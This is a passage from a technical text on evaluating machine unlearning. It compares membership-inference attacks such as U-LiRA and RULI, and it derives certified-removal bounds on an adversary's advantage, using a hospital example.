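Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. They then made 40 copies of each model and had each copy unlearn a different random set of 200 photographs from one class, which produced 10,240 models for each unlearning method. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 photographs in the class, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

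The comparison attack was the strongest of several population attacks tested. It trains a simple classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forgotten and unseen photographs, then guesses which of the rest were forgotten. Unlike U-LiRA, it learns from labelled outputs of the model under test.

Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA did about equally well. After unlearning with the two best methods, Scrub and a sparsity method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, an advantage of less than 0.10. The sparsity method continues training on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many parameters toward zero. U-LiRA's advantage against these two methods was two to three times as large. U-LiRA outperformed the population attack on every unlearning method, and the gap was also large on a language model.

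The original classifiers were only 73% accurate on new photographs, partly because each was trained on half the data without augmentation. This makes them easier to attack than well-trained classifiers, so the comparison between the attacks is more informative than the absolute numbers. The 10,240 models also come from only 256 training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 10,240 separate runs would.

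Average accuracy hides large differences between photographs. Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's $p$ for each photograph before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 target models. Most methods lowered it for most photographs, but every method raised it for some. A person who asks for deletion could therefore end up more exposed than before. The attack's success on a given photograph also depends on chance. U-LiRA usually identified one photograph easily, but gave the wrong answer for 10 of the 100 models that had unlearned it, although these models differed only in the order of their training data.

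#### Harm to retained examples

Unlearning can also expose data that nobody asked to remove. Scrub and the sparsity method each increased leakage for more than half of the retained photographs that Hayes and colleagues checked. The worst method was NegGrad+, which raises the model's error on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set, and which increased leakage for nearly 70% of those photographs.

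Many of these methods train the model further on the retain set, which probably makes it overfit those examples more. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for this extra training. Since $Q$ does not cover retained examples, an evaluator has to run the attack on them separately, before and after unlearning. This takes little extra work because the shadow models already exist.

Evaluators who use U-LiRA still have to measure the unlearned model's usefulness separately. In *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), gradient ascent (also called NegGrad) did well against U-LiRA but reduced the model's validation accuracy.

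### Attacks that ignore unlearning

RULI, the per-example attack behind Naderloui and colleagues' results on memorised photographs, works much like U-LiRA. Xiao and colleagues compared it with an attack that also uses shadow models and a likelihood ratio, but ignores unlearning. That attack compares models that trained on the example with models that never saw it. These are some of the results for forgetting random CIFAR-10 photographs, with accuracies converted to advantages in brackets:

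| Method | Attack that ignores unlearning | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 50.57% (0.01) | 50.00% (0.00) |
| Gradient ascent | 51.04% (0.02) | 87.69% (0.75) |
| SalUn | 51.87% (0.04) | 92.38% (0.85) |
| Fine-tuning | 52.09% (0.04) | 70.01% (0.40) |
| Scrub | 52.23% (0.04) | 68.67% (0.37) |
| Sparsity | 53.09% (0.06) | 70.03% (0.40) |
| SFR-on | 54.23% (0.08) | 76.75% (0.54) |

Fitting a rule to each example is therefore not enough. Suppose a photograph's score is usually 6 after training, 2 if the model was never trained on it, and −2 after unlearning. An attack fitted only to the first two cases will classify the unlearned photograph as never trained on, because −2 is closer to 2 than to 6. RULI is also fitted to the third case and will nearly always be right.

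Of the twelve approximate methods, SalUn had the third-lowest attack accuracy under the first attack and the highest under RULI. Many of the gaps in the first column are within the variation between runs, but nothing in that column suggests that SalUn has a serious problem. The models' average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since SalUn's models correctly classified 95.29% of the forgotten photographs, 92.36% of new ones and 98.61% of retained ones, all within two percentage points of retraining.

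#### Does the attack change the ranking?

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, also found that rankings depend on the attack. They compared SalUn with SFR-on, another approximate method, on CIFAR-100. They trained each attack to distinguish retained from unseen examples on a retrained model, then applied it to the unlearned models. They ranked a method higher if the attack's accuracy on its unlearned model was closer to the attack's accuracy on the retrained model.

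Under the strongest attacks, SFR-on generally did better when the model had to forget a whole class or a random 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn did better at 50%. Other attacks reversed some of these rankings, so a developer who chose the attack after seeing the results could make either method look better.

Hayes and colleagues, however, found that their population attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so they suggest that an attack that needs little compute may be enough to compare methods. The findings may be compatible. Both of Hayes and colleagues' attacks are trained to distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. Chen and colleagues' attacks, and the weaker attack of Xiao and colleagues, detect signs of ordinary training, which an unlearning method can erase while leaving other signs. If this explains the difference, an attack that needs little compute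 can be good enough for a first ranking, but only if the evaluator trains it on forgotten examples.

Even RULI's accuracy against a single unlearning method varies between experiments. Its accuracy against Scrub was 68.67% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but only 51.75% when Naderloui and colleagues used Scrub to forget random CIFAR-10 photographs. Scrub's settings may explain some of the difference. Xiao and colleagues found that Scrub's distance from retraining varied by 0.28 across five learning rates.

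They measured this distance by *distribution non-overlap*. For each example, this takes the total variation distance between the distributions of scores after unlearning and after retraining, once with the example in the forget set and once with it in the retain set. It averages the two distances, then averages the results over examples. On CIFAR-10, SalUn had a distance of 0.90 and Scrub 0.36. Retraining had 0.06 instead of 0, presumably because the estimates come from a limited number of runs.

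Xiao and colleagues then designed a method, SALA, that pulls each example's score toward the distribution it would have after retraining. Adding it to SalUn reduced RULI's accuracy from 92.38% to 52.15%. However, SALA adjusts the same kind of log-odds score that RULI uses, so RULI may no longer be a good test. An evaluator should also try attacks that the method was not designed to match, such as one that uses all the class probabilities or pools many examples.

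### What shadow models cost

Per-example attacks take far more computation than the unlearning methods they test. At the speeds Xiao and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training 256 models would take about five days on their hardware, and 10,240 runs of Scrub would take another twelve days. An evaluator can reuse the trained models for every unlearning method, but must repeat the unlearning runs for each. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one retraining run of a larger network took 39 hours, so sixteen would take 26 days.

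A sophisticated attack can do worse than a simple one when it uses few shadow models. Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, on data separate from the target model's. In ordinary membership inference on CIFAR-100, LiRA was right 74.15% of the time, while a separate cutoff on the model's confidence for each class was right 81.90% of the time. The small number of shadow models is a likely reason. An evaluator who can train only a few shadow models should therefore run simple attacks as well.

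Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate the score distributions with less compute, from a single training run. They train two models on opposite halves of the data, so that each example is new to one model, and collect scores from several late stages of training. They then merge the two models and continue training to produce the final model. On CIFAR-10, the estimated distributions differed from those based on 64 shadow models by an average total variation distance of 0.18, which is larger than many of the advantages an evaluator would want to measure. The method also gives no scores for examples that a model has unlearned, so an attack would still need unlearning runs.

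#### Auditing without shadow models

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, use no shadow models at all. They argue that a failed attack does not prove forgetting, because forgotten examples may differ from both trained and unseen ones. Their method, statistical membership inference, compares the internal features that the unlearned model computes for three groups of examples. It treats the features of the forgotten examples as a mixture:

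$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{forgotten}} \approx (1 - \rho)\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{retained}} + \rho\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{unseen}}.$$

Sun and colleagues interpret the result, $\rho$, as the share of forgetting. The basic version, SMI, finds the $\rho$ that best reproduces the covariance of the forgotten examples' features. A second version, SMI-M, uses a kernel method to compare the distributions more fully. Both repeat the calculation on random resamples of the forget set to give a range for $\rho$. The estimates stabilize at about 200 forgotten examples.

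The saving is enormous. Sun and colleagues measured these times for CIFAR-100, and the training times here assume eight shadow models at 41 minutes each:

| Method | Training shadow models | Calculating the result |
|---|---|---|
| SMI | none | 0.9 seconds |
| SMI-M | none | 4.3 seconds |
| LiRA | 5.5 hours | 1.5 seconds |
| RULI | 5.5 hours, plus unlearning | 5.7 seconds |

Every method also has to run the examples through each model it uses, at about 45 seconds per model.

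On fully retrained models, where $\rho$ should be 100%, SMI-M gave about 90% to 94% and RULI gave about 73% to 90%. When a ResNet-18 had to forget 5% of CIFAR-100, SMI-M gave 76% for Scrub, 63% for fine-tuning and 33% for Fisher forgetting, compared with 90% for retraining. An evaluator should compare these values with the retrained model's, which requires at least one retraining run.

If the mixture were exact, the total variation distance between the features of forgotten and unseen examples would be $1 - \rho$ times the distance between those of retained and unseen examples. With a $\rho$ of 0.76 and a distance of 0.60 between retained and unseen examples, the best advantage an adversary could get by applying the same rule to each example's features separately would be about 0.14.

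But the mixture assumes that each forgotten example looks either retained or unseen, while Sun and colleagues themselves argue that forgotten examples can look different from both, as SalUn's seem to. The method also pools features across examples, as a population attack does, so it can miss shifts that are clear only for individual examples. Because it runs no adversary, its result does not give an upper bound on $Q$. It is more useful as a quick check during development than as a replacement for U-LiRA or RULI.

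### Does the attacker know too much?

Developers can object that no real attacker has the knowledge these attacks require. To run U-LiRA, an attacker must know the training algorithm and the unlearning method, and have data from the same distribution as the training set. *WARP* (2025), a paper on making unlearned models harder to attack, points out that all of U-LiRA's shadow models use the same unlearning settings as the model under test. An outsider who queries a hospital's classifier through a website would know few of these details.

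Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as possible to the optimal adversary. They also note that most approximate unlearning methods come without a statement of which attackers they are meant to resist. The objection that the attack is unrealistic matters little for estimating $Q$, since the definition already allows the adversary to know both algorithms. It matters more for predicting what a particular outsider could do.

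Chen and colleagues measured how much some of this knowledge helps in ordinary membership inference. In their *audit mode*, the evaluator uses the true membership labels to choose the best cutoffs. In *attack mode*, the attacker must choose them using shadow models trained on other data. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74.15% in audit mode to 67.45% in attack mode, which reduced its advantage from 0.48 to 0.35. The confidence-based attack fell only from 81.90% to 80.30%, but on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it fell from 62.90% to 55.98%, which more than halved its advantage. Some of the difference may be selection bias, because in audit mode the evaluator chooses the cutoffs on the same examples used to score the attack.

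A developer who believes real attackers are weaker can rerun the attack without the privileged information and report both results. The second result describes the risk from an attacker with those limits, and it stops being valid if the developer later publishes the code or unlearning settings.

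## Translating between the advantage and certified removal

Failed attacks cannot show that unlearning worked, so a developer who wants to show it needs a proof that covers every possible attack. Certified removal is the standard form of such a proof. It uses two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, to limit how far the distribution of unlearned models can be from that of retrained ones. These numbers also limit the adversary's advantage, but one can infer little about $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ from a small advantage.

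### What a certificate guarantees

Two distributions $P$ and $P'$ are *$(\epsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable* if, for every event $E$,

$$P(E) \le e^{\epsilon} P'(E) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P'(E) \le e^{\epsilon} P(E) + \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0$, no event can be more than $e^\epsilon$ times as probable under one distribution as under the other. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 1.105, so an event with probability 0.200 under one distribution must have a probability between 0.181 and 0.221 under the other. If $\delta$ is positive, an event that is impossible under one distribution can have a probability of up to $\delta$ under the other.

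*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) applies these inequalities to unlearning. A method achieves $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every dataset and every training example in it, the unlearned model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable from a model retrained without that example.

Differential privacy imposes the same inequalities on any two datasets that differ in one example, so a model trained with it has certified removal of any single example without any unlearning step. But certified removal does not imply differential privacy. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Deleting an example from storage removes it exactly, with $\epsilon = 0$, but the classifier is not differentially private.

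Guo and colleagues also show that a model's parameters can be close to those of a retrained model and still reveal the deleted data. In their linear model, each training example has its own weight. Retraining without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero, so even a weight of 0.001 reveals that the example was in the training data. A certified method has to add noise to hide these small leftover weights.

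### One Newton step and some noise

Guo and colleagues' main method works for linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Training finds the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2 + b^\top w.$$

The first term is the error on the $n$ examples, the second keeps the parameters small, and $b$ is a random vector that the developer draws before training. To remove one example:

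1. Start at the trained parameters $w^*$, where the gradient of $L$ is zero. Without the example, the gradient there is $-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the example's own contribution.
2. Take one step of Newton's method, $w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss. This would land exactly on the new minimum if the loss were quadratic.
3. Bound the gradient that is left at $w^-$, called the *gradient residual*. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, its length is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With 10,000 scans and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 0.01.

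The random vector $b$ hides the residual. If $w^-$ leaves a residual $u$ under the noise $b$, then it is the exact minimum under the noise $b - u$, so retraining with $b - u$ would have produced the same parameters. As long as the noise is almost equally likely to be $b$ or $b - u$, an observer cannot reliably tell whether the parameters came from unlearning or retraining.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $c\epsilon'/\epsilon$ to each coordinate gives $\delta = 1.5e^{-c^2/2}$, where $\epsilon'$ is the bound on the residual. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, $c$ is about 4.4, so the hospital would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.044. With a squared-error loss, the Newton step is exact, so no noise is needed.

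Residuals add up over successive removals. After ten removals, the bound on the residual is ten times as large, so the same noise guarantees only an $\epsilon$ ten times as large. When the total bound exceeds the budget, the developer has to retrain.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so this analysis does not apply to them. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple alternative that shrinks the parameter vector to a fixed maximum length and then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide any difference that could remain. The developer can then train on the retain set to recover accuracy without weakening the guarantee, because computation without the forget set cannot reveal what the noise has hidden. But noise on that scale can destroy much of what the model had learned.

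### Three standards of comparison

Later definitions keep the inequalities but change what the unlearned model has to resemble.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, compare the unlearned model with the output of the same unlearning method when it receives an empty forget set and a model trained on the retain set. Guo and colleagues' definition usually requires the original training to be random, which reduces accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion. Under Sekhari and colleagues' definition, the developer can train without noise and add it only during unlearning.

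Their unlearning method is also allowed to keep only summary statistics, not the training data. If a model is the average of ten numbers, say 5.0, the developer can forget the number 8 by computing $(50 - 8)/9 \approx 4.67$. This is exact unlearning, and it needs only the old average, the count and the number to forget.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, call a method *lazy* if it leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to forget. For lazy methods, comparing with an empty forget set is the same as comparing with retraining.

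The most permissive definition allows any reference algorithm that sees only the retain set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses this definition to test certified methods for deep networks. A method that replaces every model with random parameters satisfies it with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, because the reference algorithm can produce random parameters too. The same method also satisfies Sekhari and colleagues' definition, but generally not Guo and colleagues', because retraining produces a useful model. Readers therefore need to know what a "certified" method is being compared with.

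The choice matters less for $Q$. Retraining gives every adversary zero advantage because the retrained model depends only on the retain set. The same is true of any reference algorithm that uses only the retain set, so the following bounds hold for all three definitions.

### From a certificate to a bound on the advantage

Tu and colleagues prove that if a method has $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal for whole forget sets, then every adversary's advantage satisfies

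$$\text{Adv}(G, U) \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}\right).$$

The proof first bounds how well anyone can distinguish unlearned from retrained models. Fix a split, and let an event $E$ have probability $u$ under unlearning and $r$ under retraining. Certified removal gives

$$u \le e^{\epsilon} r + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - r \le e^{\epsilon}(1 - u) + \delta,$$

where the second inequality is about the event that $E$ does not happen. Adding the two and solving for $u - r$ gives

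$$u - r \le \frac{e^{\epsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\epsilon} + 1} = 1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}.$$

We call the right-hand side $\tau$. The same argument with $u$ and $r$ swapped shows that $r - u$ is also at most $\tau$, so the total variation distance between the unlearned and retrained models is at most $\tau$.

The second step returns to the unlearning game. Against retrained models, the adversary's average rate of answering "forgotten" is the same for the forget set and the test set. Replacing the retrained models with unlearned ones changes each rate by at most $\tau$. In the worst case, one rate rises by $\tau$ and the other falls by $\tau$, so they differ by at most $2\tau$.

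At $\delta = 0$, this bound reaches 1 when $e^\epsilon = 3$, or $\epsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An advantage cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not constrain it for larger $\epsilon$.

#### A tighter bound

Tu and colleagues' paper does not contain the next bound, but it follows from the same definitions. The idea is to compare the two unlearned models in a swapped pair directly. Let $U_F$ be the distribution of the unlearned model when the forget set is $F$, and $U_T$ its distribution after the swap, when the forget set is $T$. Write $g(U_F, X)$ for the probability that the adversary answers "forgotten" when the model comes from $U_F$ and the oracle draws from $X$. The pair's average contribution to the advantage is

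$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(U_F, F) - g(U_T, F)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(U_T, T) - g(U_F, T)\big].$$

In each bracket the oracle draws from the same set and only the model differs. Neither bracket can exceed the total variation distance between $U_F$ and $U_T$, so their average can't either.

Both distributions are close to retraining on the same retain set. If $r$ is again the probability of $E$ under retraining, then

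$$U_F(E) \le 1 - e^{-\epsilon}(1 - r - \delta) \quad\text{and}\quad U_T(E) \ge e^{-\epsilon}(r - \delta).$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels $r$ and leaves

$$\text{Adv}(G, U) \le 1 - (1 - 2\delta)e^{-\epsilon}.$$

The table compares the two bounds at $\delta = 0$. The last column gives the lowest $Q$ that the tighter one allows.

| $\epsilon$ | Tu and colleagues' bound | Tighter bound, derived here | Lowest possible $Q$ |
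|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 2 | no information | 0.865 | 0.135 |

The game with three photographs shows that no general bound can be lower. Let $a$ be the retained photograph. Retraining produces a model that labels $a$ as retained and picks one of the other two at random. The unlearned model also labels $a$ as retained, but picks the forgotten photograph with probability $1 - e^{-\epsilon}/2$. This method satisfies certified removal with exactly this $\epsilon$ and $\delta = 0$. An adversary that answers "forgotten" whenever the oracle returns the photograph the model picked has an advantage of $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$.

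Bounds on ordinary membership inference against differentially private models have also become tighter. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) gives $e^\epsilon - 1$, which is useless at $\epsilon = 1$ because it equals 1.72 and an advantage cannot exceed 1. *That which we call private* (2019) gives $1 - e^{-\epsilon} + \delta e^{-\epsilon}$, which is 0.63 at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the same expression as $\tau$, which is 0.46 at those values, and notes that some cases attain it. This last bound does not apply to the unlearning game, because the adversary there compares two unlearned models that may differ from retraining in opposite directions.

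#### Attacks that alter the photographs

These limits cover every way of examining the model, including queries with slightly altered copies of a forgotten photograph. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) warns that certificates do not naturally extend to such copies. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten photographs still showed *residual knowledge*, the paper's term for when the unlearned model recognises very slightly altered copies that a retrained model does not.

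This is a weakness of methods without a certificate, but it does not let an attacker exceed the bounds. As Hsu and colleagues note, indistinguishability still holds after any further processing of the model, including using it to classify an altered photograph. A particular unlearned model can still disagree with a particular retrained one, just as two retrained models can disagree with each other.

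### Forgetting many examples

Guo and colleagues' definition covers the removal of one example, but Tu and colleagues' theorem needs a guarantee for the whole forget set. A differential privacy guarantee for single examples extends to a group of $m$ examples, but $\epsilon$ becomes $m\epsilon$ and $\delta$ grows by a factor of $(e^{m\epsilon} - 1)/(e^\epsilon - 1)$. To guarantee $\epsilon = 1$ for 100 forgotten scans this way, the hospital would have to train with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for each scan, and $\delta$ would still grow about 171-fold.

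In Tu and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, $\epsilon$ was 50 or more for each photograph and the forget set contained well over a thousand photographs, so the group guarantee has an $\epsilon$ of more than 50,000.

The group problem does not arise for a one-query adversary if the model has not unlearned anything. When the adversary receives a photograph $x$, it only has to decide whether the training set contained $x$ or some other photograph in its place. Each of these training sets differs by one photograph from the set that contains neither, so the argument for the tighter bound works with the $\epsilon$ for single photographs. Even so, at $\epsilon = 50$ the limit on the advantage is only about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ below 1. No measured advantage could contradict this limit, so these experiments do not test the theorem. Tu and colleagues chose such large budgets because smaller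 ones reduced accuracy too much.

The experiment with linear classifiers uses values of $\epsilon$ for which the theorem gives a meaningful limit. At $\epsilon = 0.8$ and 0.3, the tighter bound limits the advantage to about 0.55 and 0.26, while the measured advantages never exceeded 0.010. Because the theorem doesn't depend on experimental confirmation, a measured advantage above the limit would have revealed an error in the code. Advantages this far below the limit are weak evidence that the code is correct, since any weak attack would also produce them.

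#### Using less privacy than differential privacy

An unlearning method that uses information about which examples must be deleted can remove more of them than one that relies on differential privacy. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues show that their method can remove on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ examples before accuracy on new data drops noticeably, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For differentially private training, the number is about $n/d^{1/2}$. With 10,000 parameters, this is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and Canonne prove that the lower rate is the best possible for any method that stores only the model, so the gain depends on keeping extra information about the training data, which an intruder could steal.

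#### Requests that arrive one after another

Most developers receive deletion requests over time. Huang and Canonne prove that a lazy method that stores only the model can handle $k$ successive requests with a total $\epsilon$ of $k\epsilon$. Ten deletions at $\epsilon = 0.1$ therefore raise the limit on the advantage from 0.095 to at least 0.632.

Such a guarantee concerns the final model, but someone who collects every version may learn more from the series than from any single version. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *pointwise* certification of each release from *pathwise* certification of the whole series. Pathwise certification of $T$ releases needs about $\sqrt{T}$ times as much noise in each release as pointwise certification does. In the paper's setting, where the model has about as many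 parameters as examples, one Newton step per deletion is enough for pointwise certification and two are enough for pathwise. If the developer may keep only the published, noisy models, these numbers rise to two for pointwise and three for pathwise.

### Why a high Q is not a certificate

Suppose an unlearning method retrains perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and publishes the full list of forgotten patients in the other. The best adversary wins whenever the list appears and otherwise has to guess, so its advantage is 0.001 and $Q$ is 0.999. But the list has probability 0.001 under unlearning and 0 under retraining, so no finite $\epsilon$ can satisfy the inequalities unless $\delta$ is at least 0.001.

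With $\delta = 0.001$, however, the method qualifies for a certificate with $\epsilon = 0$. A developer who unlearns 1,000 times under that certificate should expect one complete leak. This is why researchers usually choose a $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of training examples.

The earlier method that perfectly removes 99 of 100 scans but leaves one recognisable gives a one-query adversary an advantage of only 0.01. But for the exposed scan, unlearning and retraining always produce visibly different models, so the method fails certified removal for every finite $\epsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1. The encrypted list of forgotten scans also fails certified removal, which, unlike computational unlearning, must hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power.

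The same advantage can also come from very different pairs of rates. Consider two attacks with an advantage of 0.10:

| | Answers "forgotten" on forget set | Answers "forgotten" on test set | Larger ratio | Smallest possible $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Attack 2 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 101 | 2.31 |

The first attack's larger ratio comes from the answer "never seen", with rates of 0.40 and 0.50. In the second attack, the answer "forgotten" is 101 times as likely when true as when false. Each unlearned model is within $\epsilon$ of retraining, so the probability of an answer can differ between two of them by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon}$, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues also show. The smallest $\epsilon$ at $\delta = 0$ is therefore half the logarithm of the ratio. The second attack is far more alarming for the people it identifies because it is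 almost never wrong about them.

Ordinary membership inference has a similar gap. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) constructs an algorithm whose output is certain to change when someone changes one record in a particular way, so it is not differentially private for any finite $\epsilon$. Yet an attacker who does not know the other records cannot guess membership correctly more than two-thirds of the time. Certified removal has to hold even for an observer who knows all the other data, while an attacker whose success is averaged over random datasets has much less information.

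### The trade-off curve

The advantage and the pair $(\epsilon, \delta)$ both summarize the same curve, which describes how well a test can classify models as retrained or unlearned. A test's *false alarm rate* $\alpha$ is the share of retrained models it classifies as unlearned, and its *miss rate* is the share of unlearned models it classifies as retrained. The *trade-off curve* $\beta(\alpha)$ gives the lowest miss rate of any test with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. If retrained and unlearned models have the same distribution, no test beats guessing and $\beta(\alpha) = 1 - \alpha$.

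The total variation distance is the largest gap between the curve and that line:

$$\text{TV} = \max_{\alpha}\,\big[1 - \alpha - \beta(\alpha)\big].$$

Certified removal instead requires the whole curve to stay on or above another one:

$$\beta(\alpha) \ge \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \delta - e^{\epsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\epsilon}(1 - \delta - \alpha)\right\}.$$

The distance thus measures the size of one gap, at whichever false alarm rate it occurs, while the certificate sets a constraint at every false alarm rate. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) uses the same curve to bound a membership attack's advantage separately at each false alarm rate, and concludes that the advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

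To see how much the distance can hide, consider three cases in which it is 0.46. In the first, the curve is the lowest that a certificate with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ permits. In the second, the two distributions behave like normal distributions 1.23 standard deviations apart. In the third, the method retrains perfectly 54% of the time and publishes the list of forgotten examples the other 46%. The table shows the best possible detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate:

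| False alarm rate | $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ | Normal distributions | List published in 46% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.468 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.607 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.001, the third method is about 170 times as easy to detect as the first. An evaluator who reports only the advantage would score all three the same. Plotting an attack's detection rate against its false alarm rate shows the difference and requires no additional training.

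### Gaussian certified unlearning

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, define a certificate by the curve in the middle column. Their *Gaussian certifiability* requires unlearned and retrained models to be at least as hard to distinguish as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $\mu$ apart:

$$\beta(\alpha) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \mu\big),$$

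where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. Pandey and colleagues write $\epsilon$ for this distance, but it is not the $\epsilon$ of certified removal. The guarantee must hold with high probability over the training data, and not for every conceivable dataset.

Each value of $\mu$ corresponds to a family of $(\epsilon, \delta)$ pairs. With $\mu = 1$, the smallest valid $\delta$ is 0.127 at $\epsilon = 1$, about 0.0015 at $\epsilon = 3$, and about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\epsilon = 5$. No finite $\epsilon$ is valid at $\delta = 0$, because the ratio of two normal densities grows without limit in the tails.

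The Gaussian certificate also limits the advantage in the unlearning game. In the worst case, the two models in a swapped pair lie on opposite sides of the retrained model, $2\mu$ apart. The advantage is then at most $2\Phi(\mu) - 1$, by the earlier formula for two normal distributions. This bound is 0.38 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.68 for $\mu = 1$.

#### How the certificate affects accuracy

Pandey and colleagues' main result is that one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise is enough when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. As both numbers grow, the unlearned model's error on new data approaches that of the retrained model if the number of deletions grows more slowly than about $n^{1/4}$. The earlier *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that one step was not enough with Laplace noise, which satisfies the stricter guarantee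 with $\delta = 0$.

The difference comes mainly from the amount of noise. For a given residual, the typical length of a Laplace noise vector grows with the number of parameters, while that of a Gaussian vector grows with the square root of that number. With 2,500 parameters, these factors are 2,500 and 50. A second Newton step makes the residual so small that even Laplace noise does little harm.

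Simulations with logistic regression are consistent with this. Pandey and colleagues increased the number of examples and parameters together from 500 to 5,000 and measured the difference in error on new data between unlearned and retrained models. With Gaussian noise, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, but with Laplace noise it hardly changed.

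Pandey and colleagues conclude that the older certificate is suboptimal in high dimensions. This is fair insofar as the older certificate forces developers to add noise that does little to stop typical attacks. But part of the Gaussian certificate's gain comes from a weaker guarantee about rare events. They set the parameter to 0.75 for both kinds of noise. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, the Gaussian certificate then permits a detection rate of 0.0096, compared with 0.0021 under the older one. The older guarantee is stronger for someone who fears being identified with near certainty.

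The Gaussian curve also suits repeated deletions, because several Gaussian guarantees combine into another Gaussian guarantee. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the curve to entire sequences of released models and requires the guarantee to hold for every permitted way of choosing the deletions.

### Worst cases, averages and what an evaluator can measure

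Certified removal holds for every forget set it covers, but $Q$ averages over random splits, so a method that fails badly on one forget set among the hospital's $10^{484}$ splits could still have a $Q$ of almost exactly 1. The worst case is what matters to a patient deciding whether to trust the hospital. A developer choosing between two methods may find the average more useful, since an event that practically never happens can make a worst-case $\epsilon$ large.

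A certificate requires a mathematical analysis of the training and unlearning algorithms, which researchers have done for only a few deep-network methods. But anyone who can train models and run attacks can estimate an advantage, even for a method that nobody knows how to analyse.

A measured advantage does imply something about $\epsilon$. Solving the tighter bound for $\epsilon$ shows that an advantage of $a$ requires

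$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{1 - 2\delta}{1 - a}.$$

The ordinary classifier that had unlearned nothing had a measured advantage of 0.413, which implies an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.53 when $\delta$ is negligible. This is a weak lower bound for a model that still contains all its training data. Attacks designed to be almost always right about a few examples can give much larger lower bounds.

An evaluator who has both a certificate and an attack can bound $Q$ from above and below. Suppose the best attack on a method has a true advantage of 0.05, so $Q$ is at most 0.95. If the method also has a certificate with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and negligible $\delta$ for the whole forget set, $Q$ is at least 0.905. With $\epsilon = 2$, the lower bound is only 0.135, and without a certificate it is 0.

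## Deciding whether the observer may see the original model

The adversary in the game behind $Q$ sees the unlearned model but never the original one. Real observers may have seen both. If the hospital puts its classifier online in January and removes 100 scans in March, it can't take back the original model's answers that people saved in February.

An observer with both models can try to tell whether the new one came from an unlearning method or from retraining. They can also try to work out which data the hospital removed. Retraining completely defeats detection, but it can make the removed data easier to identify.

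### Computational unlearning

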